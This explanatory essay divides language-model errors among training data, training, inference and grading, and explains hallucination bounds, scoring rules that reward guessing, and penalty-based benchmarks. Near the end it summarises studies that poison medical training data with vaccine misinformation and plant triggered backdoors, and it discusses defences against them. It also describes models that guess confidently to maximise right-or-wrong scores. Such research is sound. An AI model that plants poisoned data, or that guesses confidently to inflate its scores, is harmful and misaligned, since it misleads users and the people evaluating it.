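# Dividing the unreliability of AI outputs among data, training, inference and evaluation

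## What reliability means and how an error is assigned to a source

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and writes an answer by picking tokens one after another. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. A wrong answer can come from the text that the developer collected, the procedure that turned this text into a model, or the software that ran the model. The published error rate can also be wrong, because somebody had to write a test and grade it. Error decomposition attempts to divide the total error among these sources, usually to learn which are worth fixing.

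Accuracy is the share of outputs that a grader judges correct, averaged over a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct outputs across repeated runs, small changes of input and conditions of use. Engineers have an older, stricter definition of reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount this definition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but doubt that it carries over to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and databases. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it's unclear whether that counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate.

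Rabanser and colleagues use measurable proxies for reliability in four categories, which are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Reliability as defined above covers consistency and robustness. Predictability (whether a system's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how much damage its mistakes do) are separate questions. The old definition is still a useful reminder that a reliability figure means little without the conditions it holds for.

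### One answer, from training data to grade

Suppose a user asks in what year a small-town bridge opened, and the right answer is 1931.

The training text may contain a page with the misprint 1913, or no page about the bridge at all. A wrong answer caused by something present, mislabeled or missing in the training data is a data error.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts the text well. Later rounds usually push it towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The correct year may stand in the text and still fail to stick, because the fact appears once among billions of sentences, or because the objective rewards something other than getting dates right. The algorithm also starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A wrong output that comes from the objective, the algorithm or its random choices, with the data unchanged,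 is a training error. (Textbooks use the same phrase for the error rate on the training examples, which is a different quantity.)

Inference errors arise between the finished model and the delivered answer. The finished model might give 1931 a probability of 70%, 1913 a probability of 20%, and spread the rest over other years. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, about one user in five reads 1913. The wording of the prompt can change the probabilities. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act, can change them too, for instance by cutting off a retrieved web page just before the date. The serving hardware can also change the answer when two answers are almost equally probable. Rabanser and colleagues turned random sampling off where they could and still expected answers to vary because of rounding in the arithmetic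 and changes in server load.

Grading can also introduce errors. The answer key may itself wrongly list 1913. A grading program that searches for the string "1931" will reject "the spring of '31", and a judge model, a language model that grades another system's outputs, may accept a wrong year that is stated confidently. An evaluation error is the gap these faults create between measured and true performance.

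Faults in data, training and inference make outputs wrong. A fault in evaluation, such as an incorrect answer key, makes the estimate of their quality wrong but doesn't change the outputs, so it does no harm to the person who asked about the bridge. But if a developer uses the grades as rewards in further training, the evaluation error becomes a training error in the next version. A model rewarded for answering 1913 will give that answer more often.

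Scoring rules can do the same even when every grade is correct. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the argument that current training and evaluation reward guessing in this way.

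Surveys of hallucination, the usual name for fluent but false or unfounded output, differ in how they divide the process that produces it. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes into data, training and inference. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides development into six stages, including evaluation. The three-part list is usually enough to explain a single false statement, but judging how far to trust a reported error rate requires considering evaluation too.

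A test score is a measurement, and measurement theory distinguishes two ways a measurement can fail. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a test with wrong answer keys for 5 of its 100 questions gives a flawless system a score of 95 every time. Repeating a test can show that its score is unreliable, but someone has to read the questions to find out that it is invalid. "Reliability" can describe either the system or its score, and one can be reliable when the other is not. A system that answers at random can still have a very reliable score if the test collects enough answers.

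### Change one thing and hold the rest fixed

Every decomposition works by changing one thing, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much the error rate changes. To find the effect of the misprinted page, a researcher trains one model with it and one without it, using the same procedure. To find the effect of training, the researcher keeps the data and changes the random start or the objective. For inference, the researcher keeps the weights and changes the sampling, the wording of the prompt or the hardware. For evaluation, the researcher regrades saved answers, which is much less expensive than the data experiment, since that can cost as much as the original model.

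The share of errors assigned to a source depends on what replaces that source in the comparison. "Sampling accounts for a fifth of the errors" means that the error rate falls by a fifth when a particular alternative way of picking tokens replaces sampling. Holding everything else fixed is also difficult. Removing one page from the training set, for example, can also change the random order of the remaining examples, so the models trained with and without the page differ partly by chance. Separating the two effects requires several training runs with the page and several without it.

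Such an experiment shows a change in the error rate. A single wrong answer is much harder to assign to a source. The user who read 1913 might have read 1931 a minute later from the same model with the same data, and it is impossible to tell from the one answer which fault caused the error.

### Two systems with 80% accuracy

Instead of replacing a component with a better one, a researcher can draw a random component again and look at the spread. That gives a division into bias and variance. Bias is the part of the error that remains when one averages a system's answers to the same question. Where the answers are words or dates, the most frequent answer can stand in for the average. Variance is the spread of a result around its average when something is drawn again, and the "something" can be an answer, a test question or a whole training run. (For squared error, bias and variance add up exactly.)

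The model that gives the correct year, 1931, a probability of 70% has a variance problem. Asking it fifty times and taking the most frequent answer would almost certainly remove the error. If the model instead gave 1913 the 70%, the same procedure would turn a frequent error into a near-certain one.

Test scores have a division of their own. Mark each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, pick a question at random, and let the system answer it once. The mark varies because questions differ in difficulty and because the system may answer the same question differently next time. By the law of total variance, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies to language-model tests,

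Var(score) = item variance + prediction variance.

Let p be the system's probability of answering a particular question correctly. Item variance is the variance of p across the questions, and prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) over them. Their sum is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy (the average of p), because the terms in p² cancel. Systems with the same accuracy therefore have the same total variance, but it can be split between the two components in any proportion.

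Two systems take the same 100-question test repeatedly. System A always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong. System B gets each question right with probability 0.8, independently on every attempt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Item variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| Prediction variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| All five of five attempts correct | 80% of questions | 33% of questions |
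| Majority of five attempts correct | 80% of questions | 94% of questions |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power, and the 94% is the chance that at least three of five attempts succeed. B is far worse for a task that must go right every time, such as processing the same kind of refund day after day, but clearly better for someone who can ask five times and take a vote. Voting does not help A. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between two models of equal accuracy, and prefer the one with fixed failures because its developer can debug them or put guardrails around them. That holds only once somebody has found out which 20 questions A gets wrong, and until then a user sees the same 80% in both.

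The two systems also behave differently when retested. On a rerun of the same 100 questions, A scores exactly 80 again, while B's score typically moves by about 4 points (the square root of 0.16/100). A's stability can mislead, because its score also moves by about 4 points when the test uses 100 fresh questions from the same source. As Wang stresses, rerunning a test on the same questions shows only prediction variance, and averaging over reruns reduces only that variance. Averaging 25 runs therefore reduces the uncertainty in B's score to 0.8 points but leaves the uncertainty in A's at 4.

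Neither component measures how bad a system is, since a system that fails every question on every attempt has zero item variance and zero prediction variance. The components also don't correspond to data, training, inference and evaluation. A could always fail a question because of a gap in the data, a defect in training or a wrong answer key. Prediction variance depends on what the tester varies between attempts. Wang lists prompt formatting, answer extraction and the random seed used in training among its possible origins. Prediction variance includes error from training if the tester retrains the model between attempts, but not if the tester only resamples answers.

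### Why the shares need not add up

Taking a vote over enough attempts removes all of B's errors, so they all look like inference errors. But retraining the model until it puts its full probability on the right answer also removes them all, so they all look like training errors too, and the two shares add up to 200%.

When an error occurs only if two faults coincide, fixing either fault prevents it, so the reductions from separate repairs can add up to more than the total error rate. Suppose an answer is wrong only when a gap in the data coincides with an unlucky sample, and that this happens in 10% of cases. Filling the gap alone would reduce the error rate from 10% to zero. So would leaving the gap and replacing the random draw with a choice that avoids the unlucky token. The two reductions add up to 20 percentage points, although the error rate was only 10%.

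The shares can also add up to less than the whole error. Suppose the training text and a web page that the scaffold retrieves both carry the misprint, and either is enough to produce the wrong year. Correcting only one of them leaves the error in place, so each fault, tested alone, gets a share of zero. Both calculations are correct, because the share of an error due to the data has no single value when causes interact.

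Reviewers of the field expect sources of error to interact often. Lamba and colleagues call their three categories an abstraction and let them overlap, since incomplete data and unstable sampling may compound each other. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) concludes from earlier work that hallucinations arise from interactions among data, architecture and inference. These are judgements about the literature, but measuring an interaction between two faults requires the error rate with both present, with each alone, and with neither.

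Given those numbers, a Shapley split can divide the error among the faults. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method to divide a coalition's gains among its members. It removes the faults in every possible order, measures how much the error falls at each step, and assigns each fault its average reduction across the orders. With the data gap and the unlucky sample, removing either fault first lowers the error by all 10 points and removing the other then lowers it no further, so each is assigned 5. The method assumes that all orders deserve equal weight, that there is an agreed state in which a fault counts as removed, and that the error rate can be measured for every combination of faults, which means 1,024 combinations for just ten faults.

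The shares now add up because the method forces them to. A reader who sees "5 points from data" might expect repairing the data to leave 5 points of error, but it would leave none. The doubled misprint is also split 5 and 5, although in that case one repair alone removes no error and both are needed. The error rates for the separate combinations are more useful for deciding what to fix than the split computed from them.

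### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Learning theory has a much older division, and its parts do add up. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give it in the form that later work has mostly followed. Let R(f) be the average loss of a prediction function f on new cases, where the loss is a number that says how bad a prediction was. They compare four functions:

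- f₀, the best possible predictor
- f₁, the best predictor in the family that the developer has chosen, such as all networks of a given design
- f₂, the member of that family that fits the training examples best
- f₃, the one that the training algorithm returns when it stops

The excess error, averaged over possible training sets, is then

R(f₃) − R(f₀) = [R(f₁) − R(f₀)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)].

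The three bracketed terms are the approximation error (the family is too narrow), the estimation error (the number of examples is finite) and the optimisation error (the algorithm stopped short of the best fit). They add up because each is measured from the point where the previous one ends. The order of comparison is fixed in advance, unlike in experiments on interacting faults.

The parts of the error add up, but they aren't independent. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process, so when computing time is limited, the developer may do better to fit more examples less exactly. Bottou and Bousquet show that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one randomly chosen example at a time, is among the worst of the algorithms they compare at finding the best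 fit but among the best at predicting new cases within a given time. The optimisation error can be negative, because the function that best fits the training examples doesn't always predict best.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that bias and variance are similar to approximation and estimation error but not the same, though people sometimes treat the pairs as interchangeable. Approximation error concerns the best member of the family, whereas bias, in the textbook setting, concerns the average of the predictors trained on different samples. This average may be far from the best member.

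The classical division omits several sources of error in a deployed language model. Bottou and Bousquet assume that the examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution, that new cases come from the same distribution, that a single loss applies throughout, and that the result is a function with one prediction for each input. If most pages about the bridge give the wrong date, 1913, then the best predictor of such text also gives 1913. Excess error is measured against that predictor, so a model that repeats the mistake has none. The framework does not cover users' questions that differ from the training text, or later rounds of training with a different objective. It has no term for sampling, prompts, scaffolds or hardware, because the function is fixed, and no term for grading, because the loss is taken to be correct.

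*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to apply the three-part scheme to language models. One of these attempts fills part of the gap by adding a term for ambiguous prompts, equal to one minus the probability of the most likely reading given the prompt. If the town has two bridges and there is a 60% probability that the question refers to a particular one, the ambiguity is 0.4, and better training on the same text would not reduce it. In the same analysis, the error in the probability of a whole response is at most the sum of the errors on its tokens.

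This analysis relies on strong assumptions. The approximation error is zero only if the family includes a network that can reproduce the correct probabilities for every possible context. The construction that guarantees this has a width on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length plus one, a number with more than fifty digits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of ten tokens. The analysis also defines the "true" probabilities as those of the process that generated the training text, so they reflect any misprints in it.

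## Why correct training data still produces false answers

A model that learns from a misprinted date will probably repeat it, but correcting every misprint would not make all its answers true, because no training text contains every fact that users ask about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a model produces falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The paper also argues that the usual way of grading models keeps later training from removing these falsehoods.

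"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its running example. The chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, in day-month form, and told to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The proof is about base models, which have completed only pretraining, the first stage of training. The later stages are called post-training.

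### From producing statements to judging them

The proof relies on the idea that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A model that produced only true birthdays would give high probabilities to true birthdays and low probabilities to false ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. If a model's probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are true, the model must also produce many falsehoods.

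A finite set of plausible statements consists of the valid statements, V, and the errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. The base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

Kalai and colleagues then define a classification task, the Is-It-Valid problem. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from the same source as the training text, which makes "valid" the right label. On tails, pick one of the errors, all equally likely, which makes "error" the right label. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_IIV be the share of statements that it mislabels. Nobody needs to train or run this classifier, since it only serves the proof. The result is

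err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's output departs from the training text in one particular respect.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can accept an error. Each error comes up in the task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts it only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV.
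- It can reject a valid statement. Suppose that 30% of the training text consists of statements whose p̂ is at or below 1/|E|. They make up 15% of the task, since only half of the task comes from the text. If δ is zero, low-probability statements also make up 30% of the model's output. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder of the 30% must be errors.

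Adding the two cases gives the inequality. When the model answers questions, the correction |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 possible errors, so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

Suppose the training text doesn't give a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the correct dates, which make up half of the task. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a model error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. If 20% of questions concern such people and the model has memorised the other birthdays,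 err_IIV is 10% and the model's error rate must be at least 19.5%.

### What the inequality assumes

The inequality is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels any contribution from the classifier's mistakes.

It also requires δ to be small. The model gives some statements a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between these statements' share of the model's output and their share of the training text. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the two shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all these statements by a suitable common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, if its design allows this adjustment.

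This is a good reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, but it doesn't prove that any actual model has one. Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning. But those measurements cover four-option multiple-choice questions, not statements the model composes itself.

A model with a large δ can avoid all errors. One that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, but its output looks nothing like the training text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to anything else. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim, made by Xu and colleagues among others, that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem rules out a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text and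 also makes no errors on facts it has no way of learning.

The remaining assumptions are that a response is either right or wrong, that the question and response are enough to tell which, and that questions in training and in use come from the same mix. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic. They expect real error rates to be higher when the mixes differ or when the training text contains falsehoods. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design or on word-by-word prediction.

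### The singleton rate

Applying the inequality to birthdays requires estimating how many the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to do this from the sample alone. The chance that the next item drawn will be new is close to the fraction of items in the sample that occur exactly once.

Imagine a training text with 1,000 mentions of birthdays. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of them, and 200 other people get one mention each. The singleton rate, which is the share of mentions that are the only one for that person, is 200/1,000, or 20%. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further mentions from the same source would concern somebody who isn't in the text. A model without that person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. At a singleton rate of 20%, Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

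The 200 birthdays that the model saw once matter because their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data. The model may still have memorised all 200.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99% for any training algorithm that sees N examples. Writing sr for the singleton rate and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

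The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the answers to other questions. The third term is large unless N, the number of training examples, is very large. It is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples, 12 for a million and 90 for 10,000. Even if δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples, and guarantees nothing with 10,000. "20% in, 20% out" is a good approximation for web-scale text, but not for a small specialised collection.

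Kalai and colleagues also prove that some algorithm with δ = 0 has an error rate of at most roughly the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be much improved. The algorithm memorises every answer in the text and guesses at random on questions the text doesn't answer.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already covers this case, and the algorithm just described answers each question with "I don't know" exactly as often as the text's source does. But the people who wrote the text said it when they didn't know the answer, which has little to do with whether the answer reached the model.

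### Facts that the singleton rate does not cover

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) introduced the use of Turing's estimate. Its example is a post about somebody who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Such a post is easy to imitate, and almost every imitation is false. If half of such posts occur only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it generates. The 2025 proof extends the paper's bound to questions and "I don't know" responses. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it by giving up some calibration.

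Kalai and Vempala restrict the bound to arbitrary facts. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound becomes trivial. Arithmetic is outside the bound because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples, even if it has never seen 572 compared with 120,523.

The singleton rate gives no reason to expect one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented book or article, because publications usually appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles. This explanation is plausible but doesn't follow from their theorem.

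The Is-It-Valid inequality is more general and covers such cases, because it applies no matter why the classifier is bad. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model errs at least half the time, an approximation error that more training text can't fix.

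Models make similar errors when counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suspect the errors occur because models split words into tokens, which hide the individual letters. The inequality links all of these errors to bad classification, but it can't be used to determine whether an error came from a missing fact or an unsuitable model.

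### Why grading rewards a guess

A developer could in principle remove most invented birthdays during post-training by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this hasn't happened because right-or-wrong grading creates an incentive to guess, and they proved that this incentive holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

They then reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so it may also favour guessing.

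Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If c is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. So answering raises the expected score only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 text mistakenly prints 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. When t = 0, the penalty is zero and the rule is ordinary accuracy.

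Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt it and to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If this threshold is hidden, a model that rarely guesses does best when the penalty is high, and one that guesses often does best when it is low, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models couldn't take into account. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

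### What happens when wrong answers cost points

Accuracy alone can hide how often a model answers wrongly. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, counts unanswered questions separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally answer as many questions correctly as possible while giving few wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the older o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller GPT-5 model. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the published percentages.

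| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, it attempts 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far from cautious enough. It is right on fewer than half of the questions it answers, so with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would have scored better by never answering. The two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't show what made one of them more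 cautious.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add a better-controlled experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument. They ran four models on SimpleQA with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice and the same model judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the system outputs "I don't know". Each cell gives the score without the check and then with it.

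| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score with penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduces wrong answers in every model but also lowers accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raises every score, even when the question doesn't mention the penalty (GPT-5 goes from 0.05 to 0.28). The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile.

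Even without the check, stating the rule raises Grok 4's score at penalty 1 from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models don't adapt to the rule nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four score below zero without the check, although each question includes the scoring rule and always answering "I don't know" would score zero.

Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2026 article that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that doesn't state its rule is closer to ordinary use. Grading responses only as right, wrong or no answer also leaves out hedged answers such as "probably in autumn", which may be what a user wants.

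Some recent evaluations count wrong answers against a model. The 2026 article cites a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, gives a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on it in April 2026, the highest figure until then, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those not answered correctly, the model answered about 38% of all questions wrongly. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the SimpleQA pattern of high accuracy with very little abstention.

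The same website calls the outcome structurally inevitable, a much stronger claim than the *Nature* article makes. Separate penalised scores don't yet amount to the reform that Kalai and colleagues propose, because developers can still advertise accuracy. Even SimpleQA results are often reported as a single accuracy figure, although the benchmark was built to count wrong and missing answers separately.

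### How far the argument reaches

The theorem holds for any base model, but it gives a useful bound only where δ is small. After post-training, δ may be large, in which case the theorem guarantees little about the chatbots people use. Kalai and colleagues (2026) say follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relation between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

Guessing provably maximises a right-or-wrong score. The explanation for these chatbots also depends on a conjecture that hallucinations survive because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models with such scores in mind. This is plausible, given how prominently companies publish benchmark results. A direct test would post-train one base model twice, once with right-or-wrong rewards and once with penalties for wrong answers, and compare the wrong answers each version gives. The SimpleQA experiment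 can't replace this test, because it only changes how finished models are prompted and scored.

Post-training may also add false answers for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

Another objection is that abstaining makes a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues (2025) themselves cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A system that answers "I don't know" to anything outside its database avoids false answers, but it can't do most of what people use language models for.

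Many false answers also don't come from missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors*, Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist is being described. Two further questions test whether the model can answer correctly about that fact for each scientist separately.

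Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, both without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its low-reasoning setting, got 23.9% of the questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share ranged from 36% to 80% across the eight model settings. Models failed both separate questions in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

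Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining that override the decisive fact. They didn't have access to the training data, so they couldn't measure how often the models had seen each association. In their own check, the models made fewer errors in every setting when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

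None of this refutes Kalai and colleagues. The questions force a choice between two names, and Hu and colleagues say their study doesn't cover answers invented because the model lacks the knowledge. The questions also select for confusion between similar people, so the 61% does not estimate how often chatbots err in general. But the result does show that there is a substantial class of errors that adding facts to the training text would not fix and counting singletons in it would not explain.

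### Data coverage, training objective and grading

When a model invents birthdays, the coverage of its training data determines which questions it can't answer. In the example where 20% of questions concern people missing from the text, adding their birthdays would remove practically all the errors. Keeping the text but replacing the training objective with one that makes the model say "I don't know" whenever it has no information would do the same. Each repair therefore gets credit for the whole 20%, as with the data gap and the unlucky sample. But the first repair gives the user the right date, while the second only tells the user that the model doesn't know.

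When a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model may confidently invent one because the pretraining objective rewards output that resembles the training text, which usually gives a date where a birthday belongs. By the definitions used here, the missing birthday is a data error and the invented one is a training error, although both labels apply to the same wrong answer.

The grading rule makes o4-mini look slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is an evaluation error for anyone who cares about wrong answers as well as right ones. It didn't cause any of these wrong dates in the base model. It causes further wrong answers only if developers use the resulting scores to train or select models, and the experiments so far don't measure how many it adds that way.

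## Data and training faults that test scores do not show

A model may invent a birthday because its training text lacks the real one. Training text can also contain falsehoods. Even with the same text, different random choices during training can produce noticeably different models. Researchers have tested these effects separately, by replacing a little of the data or by repeating the training run on the same data. Both kinds of experiment have produced models that behaved differently despite almost identical scores on ordinary tests.

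### False medical text in the training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) studies the effect of false training data. TechSpot reports that the researchers started from The Pile, a popular collection of training text, and targeted three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. In one version they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion, with vaccine misinformation. This led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the researchers, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

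That wording is ambiguous. If 20% of responses were harmful before, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring the share to about 21%, and an increase of 4.8 percentage points to 24.8%. Either change is modest, but large for an effect of only 0.001% of the data.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the harmful content came in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, also reports that popular benchmarks failed to detect the corruption.

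A benchmark score averages over many topics, so a fault in one topic barely changes it. Suppose a test has 1,000 medical questions, five of them about vaccines. A model that gets all five wrong instead of right loses half a percentage point. At 60% accuracy, the choice of questions gives the score an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so the loss would be hard to notice. Exam questions are also usually multiple choice, and a model that answers them correctly can still write harmful advice in response to a leading prompt.

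*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* warns that false data can also enter a finished model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Benchmark scores may fall if the false data affects the answers to enough questions, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that the data is clean.

The 0.001% figure is not a threshold for other models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Nearly the same number of bad documents was enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Backdoors differ from false claims about vaccines, so the result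 may not apply to such claims, but it is a reason to doubt that a larger training set dilutes such faults.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's responses against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check requires no access to the training data and doesn't depend on what caused the falsehood. According to the clinical review, it caught 91.9% of harmful responses (its recall) and had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, of 85.7%. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, works out to about 80% from these figures, but the review reports 81.3%.

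About one alarm in five is therefore false, and the proportion would be higher wherever harmful responses are rarer than in the test. For example, if half of the tested responses were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the check flags about 23% of harmless responses. At that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be correct in a hospital where 1% of responses are harmful.

### Many models from the same data

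Even with clean data, a training pipeline can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a pipeline underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The models they studied are old now, but the problem they describe isn't specific to those models.

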